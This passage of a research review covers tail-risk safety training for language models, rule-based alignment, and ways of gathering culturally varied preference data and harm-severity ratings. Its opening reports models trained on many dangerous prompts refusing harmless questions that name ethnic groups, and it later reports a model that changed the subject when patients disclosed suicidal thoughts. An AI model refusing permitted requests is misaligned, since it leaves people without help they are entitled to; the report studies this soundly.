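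Too many dangerous prompts can also teach a model to refuse harmless ones. In the tests in Helpful and Harmless, this happened with questions that named certain ethnic groups. The developer should therefore collect harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones, such as how to store pesticides safely, and ask raters to compare a helpful answer to each with an unnecessary refusal. Their choices can then teach the model to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones.

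Reweighting also depends on knowing how common the harm is. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare mental-health conversations can greatly change its estimates. If the true value of $p$ were three times the developer's figure, the rare cases would need three times the weight.

OpenAI's updated model gave unacceptable responses to 8% of mental-health test cases chosen for their difficulty, but the company cautions that such error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. To estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, OpenAI would need to know the probability $q$ that each kind of case entered the test, which people who search for difficult cases seldom know. Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that nobody collected, because its $q$ is zero.

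### Penalising the worst outcomes

Safe RLHF limits a model's average cost. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. Consider the harm done by 1,000 responses from each of three models:

| Model | Harmful responses | Average harm | Average harm in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 responses do 1 unit each | 0.10 | 1 |
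| B | 1 response does 90 units | 0.09 | 9 |
| C | 10 responses do 1 unit each | 0.01 | 1 |

Model B has a slightly lower average than A, although its one bad response does far more damage than any of A's. The last column gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that considers only the worst outcomes. If $Q(u)$ is the level of harm that a share $u$ of responses do not exceed, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ is

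$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(u)\,du$$

For B, the worst 1% consists of ten responses, one with 90 units of harm and nine with none, so the CVaR is 9. Training against this measure would favour A over B. But the result depends on $\alpha$. Over the worst 10%, A still averages 1 unit of harm and B averages 0.9, so training would slightly favour B.

Stochastic dominance is a stricter test. When each model's responses are ranked from least to most harmful, one model dominates another if its response does no more harm at any rank and less harm at at least one. C dominates A, but neither B nor C dominates the other. Some of C's mildly harmful responses share a rank with harmless responses from B, while B's worst response does more harm than C's worst.

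Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, built a training method around this idea. They tested seven versions, each weighting the worst outcomes differently, against ordinary Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model. The version weighted by CVaR gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but two other versions did worse than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%. They used the same cost model to guide training and to judge the responses, so the cost model's own mistakes would not show up in these results.

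A separate AI judge compared the models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. A version that gave more weight to high harm scores without ignoring the rest had a clearer advantage over Safe RLHF, with less harmful responses on 30% of prompts and more harmful ones on 21%.

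The CVaR version also scored lower than Safe RLHF on the reward model's measure of helpfulness. Its responses scored as more harmful on average, even though its worst responses scored as less harmful. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the loss of helpfulness may be worthwhile in medicine or law. In a general chatbot, it would mean worse answers for many people who pose no danger.

The method from Chittepu and colleagues also doesn't strictly enforce dominance. The training constraint adds up the ranks at which the new model is better than its starting version and leaves out those at which it is worse. A model could therefore meet the constraint through many small improvements while its worst responses became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues say that such reversals typically shrink towards zero by the end of training, but a catastrophic harm could occur in too small a share of responses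 to be noticed.

### Which tail does the objective measure?

A harmful response may be rare because few people send the prompt or because the model seldom answers it badly. Liu and colleagues measure the worst responses to each prompt, then average the result over all prompts. Their objective accounts for rare responses but not for rare prompts, because a dangerous prompt that makes up one in a million prompts gets only a millionth of the weight. Chittepu and colleagues pool the harm scores of all prompts and responses, so a rare prompt can count among the worst cases if training happens to sample it.

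Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a single model with an adjustable level of caution, so a medical service can use a stricter setting than a creative-writing tool. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, it performed about as well as separate models trained for particular settings. But for catastrophic harms, the developer would have to control the setting, because a person who wanted help with a weapon would choose the least cautious one.

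These experiments used familiar harms. An earlier study, *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), tested the approach on the sentiment and toxicity of text. Using it against mass-casualty harm is therefore an extrapolation.

### Why no objective can supply missing data

In the simplest kind of reweighted training, the loss is a sum over examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

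Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A harm with no examples adds nothing to the sum, however large a weight the developer wants to give it.

Tail-risk methods can still have this problem. They score new responses that the language model writes during training, but the scores come from a cost model trained on existing data. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the gold reward, which reflects what people really want, from the proxy reward, which a model learns from preferences and can get wrong.

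Suppose model B's one terrible response belongs to a type missing from the data, and the cost model gives it 0.5 units instead of 90. The average over B's worst 1% of responses is then 0.05, so B looks much safer than A or C, which both score 1. Averaging over a smaller share of responses doesn't help, because even B's worst response appears to do only half as much harm as theirs.

The language model must also write the dangerous response during training. If it does so once in a million attempts, a training run with 100,000 sampled responses has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers therefore need to find examples of the harm before a new objective can do much to reduce it.

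### Can written rules replace comparisons?

The strongest alternative for catastrophic harms is to replace human comparisons entirely with written rules. A developer doesn't need hundreds of people to compare answers to learn that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone kill thousands of people. It can write a rule against such help, have a model apply the rule to many prompts, and train on the results, as in constitutional AI.

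A rule can cover a new weapon before anyone asks about it. With rules, the developer can also train on refusals without storing workable instructions, and fewer people have to read disturbing material. A rule can state that no amount of helpfulness justifies assisting mass murder, whereas a reward model combines helpfulness and harm into a single score. Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice, described earlier, give some support for using rules, since that training worked well only when Claude had rewritten the responses to fit its constitution.

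But people can write rules only for the harms they have thought of. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The update made some long-standing goals more explicit, including that a model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress and should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. At the same time, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

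A rule also has to be precise enough to apply. "Never discuss dangerous diseases" would stop a chatbot from helping a nurse, while an attacker could easily evade "never help with a biological attack" by not stating their purpose. Writing a precise rule requires deciding which technical details would meaningfully help an attacker, and that takes the same specialist knowledge as judging a comparison.

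A model can also notice a danger and fail to follow up on it. The psychiatric intake study compared a language model with clinicians as they interviewed simulated patients. The model detected safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, but explored the details of those concerns less than half as often. In most of its interviews, the patient disclosed passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead without a plan to act, and the model changed the subject. The model was conducting interviews, not applying a written rule, but a model applying a rule could fail in the same way.

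AI judges have similar weaknesses. *MindEval* (2025) compared GPT-5's ratings of mental-health conversations with those of four psychologists. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of at most about 0.38 with any one psychologist's, but between about 0.56 and 0.75 with the psychologists' average, depending on what they were rating. An AI judge may therefore represent a group of experts better than it does any one of them. But correlation depends mostly on ordinary cases, so a judge could agree well with experts overall and still miss a rare response that would have endangered someone's life.

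People and an AI judge can agree and both be wrong. When Ji and colleagues checked PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. But raters saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before deciding. If GPT-4 missed a danger, its explanation could have led the rater to miss it too.

For catastrophic harms, rules are probably a better starting point than examples, because waiting for examples is unacceptable and collecting them is dangerous. Specialists can then write cases that each rule should block, such as a disguised request for help with a weapon, and cases it should allow, such as a legitimate question from a vaccine researcher. They can test the AI judge on these cases before it labels any training data. This would take far fewer expert judgements than a full preference dataset. No published experiment has shown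 that this approach prevents catastrophic misuse, so the argument for it is extrapolated from milder harms.

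## Which collection methods bring in preferences from more cultures?

Developers can recruit raters from more countries, show them more varied responses, ask native speakers about their own culture, turn survey answers into synthetic comparisons, or consult the public about a model's rules. Varying the responses costs the least and works well in experiments, although those experiments used an AI judge instead of human raters. The datasets that cover the most countries either have very few raters in most of those countries or contain no human choices.

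### Recruiting more widely

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people in late 2023 to fill in a survey and then hold six conversations with language models. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models answered the participant's opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the highest-scoring model.

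The software stored each slider position as a number from 1 to 100, so PRISM records which response a person preferred and by how much. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people use such scales differently, so one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

The survey asked about age, religion, ethnicity, education, country of birth and country of residence. Participants also described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an imaginary AI. Every score links to the profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check, for example, whether religious participants preferred different answers about grief.

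The profiles also show that people disagree about how important it is for a model to share their values. Participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. Their ratings for alignment with their values averaged 54 and varied widely.

PRISM's weakness is that it has few participants from most countries. Only the UK and US samples are matched to the census. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 smaller national studies, with quotas meant to recruit similar numbers of people from each region of the world. Oh and colleagues later found only seven countries besides the UK and US with more than 20 participants. Agarwal and colleagues criticise PRISM as heavily skewed towards Western and highly educated people.

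Later waves of a study can shrink such small groups further. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants. Three of them were born in India, and about 47% lived in the UK or US.

Recruiting more participants the same way would be affordable. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay totaled roughly £16,000, not counting platform fees or the researchers' time. But the recruitment platform had few workers in many countries, and a larger budget would not change that.

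### Giving raters a real choice

Recruiting a devout rater achieves little if all the responses they can choose from are secular. A model normally generates each candidate response without taking the others into account, so if its first reply to a grieving user is secular, its fourth probably will be too.

Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to appear if the set already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues do this with a one-line prompt that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and then explains how to separate them. The model writes all four in a single output, so it generates each response with the earlier ones in its context.

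On the everyday prompts from the five-country survey, the share of candidate sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, averaged across models, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt mentions neither religion nor security. Naming these values in it would probably raise both shares further, but developers would then get variety only on the differences they had thought to name.

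The training experiment described earlier, which compared independent responses with varied ones, covered all four Inglehart-Welzel values. The prompts and the responses from 21 models came from PRISM. Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of adapting a model: direct preference optimisation (DPO), supervised fine-tuning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and showing the model ten examples, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the chosen responses. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and here the reward came from comparing the model's new answers with responses in the dataset.

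With independent responses, all four methods largely failed to move the models towards the chosen value, even when the responses came from 21 models. With varied responses from one model, models trained with the three methods that change parameters gave answers closer to that value than the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time, where 50% means no change. The gains for traditional values described earlier therefore don't depend on DPO.

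Training towards secular and self-expression values improved too, although the models already favoured them. This makes sense, because a rater's choice between two equally secular replies doesn't show how much the rater cares about secularity, and the reward model learns from other differences, such as length or tone.

The AI judge that picked the preferred responses matched hand-made labels on 86% of test comparisons for the traditional-secular scale and 78% for the other scale. These figures don't measure whether people with traditional values would like the resulting model, which depends partly on how well the model writes responses that reflect their values. A model that usually gives secular comfort may write a caricature of religious comfort, which a devout rater would choose only because the alternatives were worse.

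### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues then used the technique to collect people's choices for their Community Alignment dataset. In the first turn of each conversation, a rater saw a Llama model's default answer and three responses the model had written together to differ from one another. The conversation continued for two to four turns, and raters wrote their own prompts after the first.

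The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries. It covers far fewer countries than PRISM but has far more raters in most of those five. The median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which gives researchers a better chance of telling a stable preference from a passing one.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. When each prompt has only one rater, as in PRISM, nobody can tell whether two people chose differently because they disagree or because they saw different prompts. Having several people rate the same prompt removes that ambiguity, but ten is a small sample. If seven of ten people prefer a response, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

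Raters also explained 44% of their comparisons in writing. Someone who picks a religious reply to a grieving user may value its religious content, or may find it shorter and warmer. A reward model trained only on the choice can't distinguish these reasons. PRISM also collected written feedback, but generally on a whole conversation, so the feedback is harder to connect to a particular choice.

An outside test of the Community Alignment dataset gave mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the dataset's comparisons and checked the model's answers against each country's scores in the GLOBE study of managers. The match improved moderately for India but not for Brazil, even though Brazil had more training examples. GLOBE scores are an imperfect test of this dataset because they measure a country's average cultural values, while the dataset records what individuals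 like in a chatbot's replies.

This kind of collection is expensive. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, which is only a guess, pay alone would have totaled between about $220,000 and $700,000. Adding the next 15 countries at the same scale would be a serious expense for a university but a small one for a leading AI company.

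### Asking native speakers about their own culture

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected questions about particular cultures. Questions on general topics can miss cultural preferences, since a person in Cairo could rate thousands of answers about travel plans and public speaking without revealing much about Arab culture. The *CARE* dataset has 3,490 questions, with native speakers' judgements on about 31,700 responses in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese.

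The researchers began with existing collections and removed generic questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. This left very few questions about social norms and everyday common sense, probably because people seldom write down what the people around them already know. The researchers therefore asked international students to write more of these questions. The students searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and drew on what had surprised people who moved between countries. Nine language models answered each question, and native speakers ranked the answers and scored them from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness.

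Guo and colleagues then trained four fairly small models on pairs of the best and worst answers to each question. GPT-4o scored the models out of 10 on 150 held-out questions per culture. The table shows average scores before and after DPO training.

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
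| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues also compared CARE with general-purpose preference data. CARE gave better results in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and culture, and slightly worse results in the other two. They emphasise that the general datasets were 3 to 17 times larger. Judging by the sizes they list, this is true of the main Arabic and Japanese datasets, but the largest Chinese one was only about a third larger than CARE, and some of the others were smaller.

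CARE most likely succeeded because its comparisons were more relevant. In a general dataset, one answer may win because it is more honest or better organised, and the comparison gives no information about etiquette at a Japanese funeral. In CARE, the winning answer is usually the one that gets the culture right. Two of the three general datasets were also translations of synthetic English data. CARE differed from the general datasets in both its questions and who judged the answers, so the experiment can't show how much the native raters contributed.

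The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the test favoured CARE. But training on CARE also improved most results on two outside benchmarks of cultural knowledge, with an exception for Arabic on one of them.

### Why did weaker models gain less?

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already have some knowledge of a culture but does little for those that have none. Training on comparisons can make a model favour good answers over bad ones, but it can't do this if the model lacks the facts a good answer needs, such as what a particular festival is. After training, Mistral-7B's scores on Chinese social norms rose from 3.93 to 4.53, while its scores on Chinese cultural entities, such as named foods and places, fell from 3.03 to 2.43.

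The averages fit this explanation less well. Llama3.1-8B started with the second-lowest score in Chinese and Arab culture, yet it gained more than any other model in all three cultures. Although the paper doesn't test this, the model's low starting scores may have come from a habit of answering badly, which comparisons can correct more easily than a lack of knowledge.

An experiment with Japanese gives better evidence that knowledge matters. Other researchers had trained a version of the Llama model on a large amount of Japanese text, which raised its score by about three points, from 2.63 to 5.69. Training that version on CARE's comparisons added about a third of a point, bringing it to 6.01, slightly above the 5.82 of a standard Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters. A developer whose model knows little about a culture should therefore probably spend money on text from that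 culture before paying for comparisons.

Only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers made the main judgements, and nine others checked samples. The checkers agreed closely with them, which suggests that the judgements were accurate, but also that most of the questions had answers that informed locals share. Two people can probably identify a rude way to refuse an invitation, but they can't represent the range of opinion on religion or family across the Arab world.

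### Turning survey answers into comparisons

Social scientists have already interviewed nationally representative samples of people in many countries where AI companies have no raters. PLURAL, the dataset from Agarwal and colleagues, converts those interviews into training data. The first release has about 500,000 synthetic comparisons for 20 countries, based on answers from 100 people in each. The same process could cover all 92 countries in the Integrated Values Survey. It has four steps:

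1. Keep the survey questions about what people ought to do or value, such as the importance of family compared with leisure. Drop those about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services.
2. Select respondents who match their country's population by sex, age and education.
3. Give a language model one respondent's profile and answers to a group of related questions. The model writes a realistic dilemma, a response that fits the person's answers and a plausible response that doesn't.
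4. Have a model expand both responses into the style of a chatbot.

Training on these comparisons brought a small model's answers closer to the GLOBE scores of five countries, reducing the error by up to 27.7%. Making the dataset did not require recruiting or paying any new raters.

But no survey respondent saw the dilemmas or the responses. A respondent may have said only that family is very important. A model then generates a dilemma, such as whether to accept a job offer abroad, along with the advice a family-minded person would give and objections that sound reasonable. If that model has learned about Japan mostly from foreign descriptions, all its Japanese comparisons will reflect how foreigners see the country. Training on such data could teach a model the stereotypes of the models that wrote it and make those stereotypes look like the findings of a national survey.

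Some evidence suggests that the synthetic comparisons preserve information from the survey answers. A classifier of the kind described earlier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from survey answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic comparisons. The spread of values within each country also changed little. In a test for India, Agarwal and colleagues compared PLURAL with synthetic data based on invented personas instead of survey answers. With the same number of training examples, PLURAL reduced the error by 18.1% and the persona data reduced it by 7.0%. The real answers therefore added something that the models wouldn't have written on their own.

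The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare responses from differently trained models. The table gives the estimated probability that an evaluator chose the PLURAL model's response.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% (not significant) | Not tested | 57% (not significant) |

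These results show that people could recognise the difference, but they overstate how often people would notice it in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most. Evaluators also judged only which response was more typical of values commonly held in their country. This question made sense because the evaluators were disproportionately young and male, so their own preferences would not have represented their country's. But a stereotyped response can seem typical, and an Indian evaluator might recognise a deferential answer as characteristically Indian without wanting it from a chatbot.

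Training removed much of the variety that the dataset preserved. In the results described earlier, about 18% of the variation between countries survived training with DPO. When Agarwal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead, about 30% survived. At least part of the loss therefore comes from the training method, so better data alone won't recover it.

A developer could check synthetic comparisons for invented cultural preferences by showing a sample to people from each country and asking which response they prefer. This would require far fewer raters than collecting a full dataset, and frequent disagreement with the synthetic labels would suggest that they misrepresent people's preferences.

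### Learning from a few comparisons

For most countries, PRISM has too little data to train a good reward model from scratch. Oh and colleagues propose steerable cultural preference optimisation, which starts with a general reward model and adjusts it using a country's comparisons.

The first is a filter. The general model calculates the probability that the rater's chosen response would win. If that probability is above a threshold, such as 50%, the method drops the comparison because it probably reflects a taste that people share everywhere.

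The second part gives each remaining comparison a weight. If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the general model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, the weight is

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a comparison gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scored the rater's choice 1 point below the alternative, and 0.05 if it scored it 3 points below. Small disagreements count most. Oh and colleagues reason that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion.

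That assumption is risky for cultural preferences. If the general model strongly favours secular comfort, the method will treat a devout rater's choice of a prayer as an extreme disagreement and almost ignore it. The weighting can capture a preference for a more formal tone, but it may discard the deepest cultural differences along with the errors.

The measured benefit is small. Across seven countries, the tuned version predicted held-out choices with 63.4% accuracy on average, compared with 62.1% after ordinary training on all of each country's comparisons. With a larger and newer reward model, the best version was ahead by less than 0.2 percentage points. The paper's figure of up to 7 points comes from one country, Mexico, where the test involved only a handful of people. But the filter does seem to choose useful data, since average accuracy was about 3.5 points lower when the researchers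 kept a random selection of the same size instead.

Filtering without weighting gave an average accuracy of 46.9%, worse than guessing. A model trained only on cases it got wrong can learn to reverse its judgements in general, including the good ones.

Oh and colleagues also report accuracy on what they call "true country-specific" preferences, which are all the test comparisons in which the general model disagreed with the rater. A high score shows that training has moved a reward model away from its original predictions. It doesn't show that the new predictions reflect the country's preferences, because the comparisons also include careless clicks, personal quirks and plain errors by the general model. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that only ethnographic research could establish which preferences are authentically cultural.

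Their figures suggest that much of the subset is noise. The general model got about 41% of the test comparisons wrong, and all of these went into the subset. Ordinary training corrected about 27% of them but raised overall accuracy by less than 4 points, so the trained model must also have gotten wrong roughly 13% of the comparisons that the general model got right. If most of the disagreements had reflected a shared national taste, a model trained on other people from the same country should have done much better.

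All the data is also in English. A Chilean may choose differently between English answers than between Spanish ones, and Oh and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work in other languages.

### Does it matter how developers combine the ratings?

A developer can recruit a diverse group of raters and then lose most of the benefit by taking a majority vote. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied both who gives the ratings and what developers do with them. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person scored five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

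Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. When Ali and colleagues trained separate models on each group's ratings, the models differed by only about 3 to 5 percentage points in the qualities they had been trained on.

Changing how they handled disagreement had a larger effect. They trained seven models of different kinds on the toxicity ratings and measured how far toxicity fell compared with no training.

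| What the developers did with disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping them all, although, like the vote, it reduces about three ratings per answer to one, so the number of ratings is at most part of the explanation. The vote probably does worse because it discards information about degree. An answer that two people find mild and one finds appalling gets the same label as an answer that everyone finds mild. Requiring full agreement also did poorly, but that result is less informative because people disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little data.

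The rating scale also mattered. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a choice between toxic and not toxic, although the two-option version also left out everyone who gave a neutral rating. When the researchers trained for lower toxicity and more emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

Ali and colleagues found that preserving disagreement among raters reduced toxicity in answers about gender, which is narrower than their conclusion that inclusive methods can make a model safer. The study doesn't show that the models represented minority views better, because the researchers measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than how satisfied each group was. Because they varied the raters and the design in separate experiments, a developer can't tell from the study whether preserving disagreement would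 help more with a culturally diverse group than with a uniform one. The two countries studied, the United States and Germany, are both Western, and the paper highlights differences between sexes, political camps and ethnic groups rather than between Americans and Germans.

Anyone who pays several people to rate the same response should keep all the ratings, because storing them costs almost nothing and later researchers can calculate the majority from them.

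### Asking the public about the rules

A company that trains its models from written rules can ask the public to help improve those rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company tried this with its Model Spec. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries reviewed answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. About a third lived in the US, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

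OpenAI had each person rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Three of the responses expressed different realistic opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. This addressed the problem of uniform candidate responses, much as Zhang and colleagues did. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

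The 80% may overstate how much the rules helped the ranking model match people's choices. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which could explain part of the match.

OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to what people wanted. A reasoning model proposed and tested new wording, and separately a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. Only the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Company reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

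This input probably reached training, but only indirectly. OpenAI doesn't report using the rankings as comparisons to train a model. It said it would put the adopted changes into the next version of the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. A participant in Kenya could therefore influence a model if their preference became a proposal, passed internal review and changed the Spec's wording enough to alter later training. OpenAI hasn't published any measurement of how much this process changed a model's behaviour. It did release the rankings, so other developers can train on them directly.

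The project also wasn't set up to find minority preferences. OpenAI concentrated on views shared across the whole group. It says some disagreements reveal cultural divides that no single default can satisfy, and it hopes to develop several defaults in future. The project also involved little public deliberation. Participants ranked the responses individually, without hearing one another's reasons, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

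OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies before this consultation, also with around 1,000 people. Repeating the consultation with people who don't read English would probably add more new preferences than enlarging the same group, since the language requirement excludes many of the people whose views are missing.

### Cost, reach and weaknesses

The costs in this table are rough judgements except for PRISM's participant pay, which follows from the published rate and average time.

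| Method | Cost | Reach | Who speaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide recruitment (PRISM) | Low: about £16,000 in pay | 75 countries of birth | English-speaking online workers | Very few people in most countries |
| Negatively correlated sampling | Very low: one extra prompt | Any existing group of raters | Nobody new, but raters have more to choose from | The model may caricature unfamiliar values |
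| Large multilingual collection (Community Alignment) | High | Five countries | 3,603 paid raters with some English | Expensive to extend to more countries |
| Native-language collection (CARE) | Moderate | Three broad cultures | Nine native speakers, plus nine who checked samples | A handful of people stand for each culture |
| Synthetic data from surveys (PLURAL) | Low where a good survey exists | 20 countries, extendable to 92 | Survey respondents, through a language model | The model invents the dilemmas and responses |
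| Steerable cultural preference optimisation | Low: reuses existing data | Seven countries | PRISM's raters | Gives the strongest disagreements the least weight |
| Keeping every rating | Low if several people already rate each response | Tested in the US and Germany | Everyone who rated, including those outvoted | No evidence yet that it improves cultural representation |
| Public input on rules (OpenAI) | Moderate | 19 countries | About 1,000 people who read English | The company decides which views become rules |

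## Do cultures agree on the gravest harms, and can one dataset serve both aims?

People in different countries largely agree on which broad kinds of harm are worst, but they rank many individual harms differently. One dataset can cover both severe harms and cultural disagreement about them, as long as people from each culture judge the same severe cases. A random sample of conversations would rarely produce such judgements.

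### Severity rankings in eight countries

The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. It covered 66 types of harmful post, and about 100 people in each country rated each type. In one example, a post calls the people of a certain country insects. Participants stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately. The researchers put everyone's amounts on a common scale and averaged the two answers to get a severity score.

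The countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the ranking. In every country, the six most severe types included at least one harm to a vulnerable group, such as children. The most common category among the six was mass-scale harm, which includes terrorism and the sale of human organs. Clickbait ranked last in six countries and second to last in the other two. The countries disagreed most about the middle of the ranking, especially about selling marijuana.

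This pattern results partly from how the overall ranking is calculated. A harm can reach the top only if most countries rank it near the top, while a harm that half the countries rank first and half rank last ends up in the middle. The top-six result avoids this problem, but it concerns broad categories, so two countries could have different mass-scale harms in their top six.

Countries also disagreed widely about some grave harms. The sexualisation of minors ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another, and graphic violence involving child abuse ranked 35 places higher. The median rank of the mass-scale harms was 15 in Egypt but 42 in Turkey. Small samples and differences in translation could explain some of these gaps. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask people for their reasons, and they warn against guessing at them from cultural stereotypes.

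Saakyan and colleagues later used the same survey's ratings of how upsetting each post was. When they counted any rating above the lowest as "unsafe", all 66 types were unsafe. They found differences only after raising the threshold, and then just two types (3%) were culturally sensitive, compared with about 10% in most of the other datasets. So the people surveyed seem to have agreed that all these posts were harmful and disagreed mainly about how harmful.

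The survey also shows that severity ratings depend heavily on the scale used. Americans scored images of child exploitation about 15 times as high as clickbait when they named sums of money, but only 1.9 times as high on a five-point scale. A dataset with a few fixed severity levels could likewise make the worst harms look much closer to mild ones than people consider them to be.

Facebook funded the research, and one of the researchers later took a job there. The 66 types of harm came from the rules of social media platforms, mostly written from an American point of view, so the survey may have missed harms that people suffer elsewhere. It also covered posts rather than AI responses, so nobody rated a chatbot's help with a mass-casualty weapon. Broad agreement about such help is an inference, though a reasonable one given how highly people ranked mass-scale harms.

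People can also agree that something is harmful but disagree about what to do about it. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* describes a study in which people in most countries outside the US favoured compensation, apologies and naming the offender, but were less keen on removing content or banning users. Raters from two cultures could similarly agree that a message is abusive but prefer different replies from a chatbot.

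### Disagreement within one country

People from the same country also disagree, particularly about borderline cases. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such cases. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write each one at 11 levels of harm, from harmless to unambiguously harmful. An algorithm then chose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, covering varied harms and values. The researchers set it to take 64% of the 150 from the middle three levels and only 1% from each extreme.

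One hundred people recruited through Prolific rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm. One such prompt asked which tools academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm, a question that could come from a student or someone in danger.

The content of a prompt predicted its ratings much better than the rater's background did. Features such as a risk to children or a criminal act explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Some traits changed how much weight people gave to particular harms, but these effects were small.

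All the raters were in the US and worked in English, so the study can't show how cultures differ. It does show that a dataset could record wide disagreement even if all its raters were in one country. A developer who sees raters split over a prompt shouldn't assume that culture is the reason.

The study is also weak evidence about the gravest harms, because only four or five prompts came from the top two levels. Raters gave more weight to immediate, physical dangers than to psychological or social ones. If people elsewhere do the same, raters may underestimate a catastrophe that develops slowly or through institutions, although the study didn't test this.

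### Harms that outsiders may not recognise

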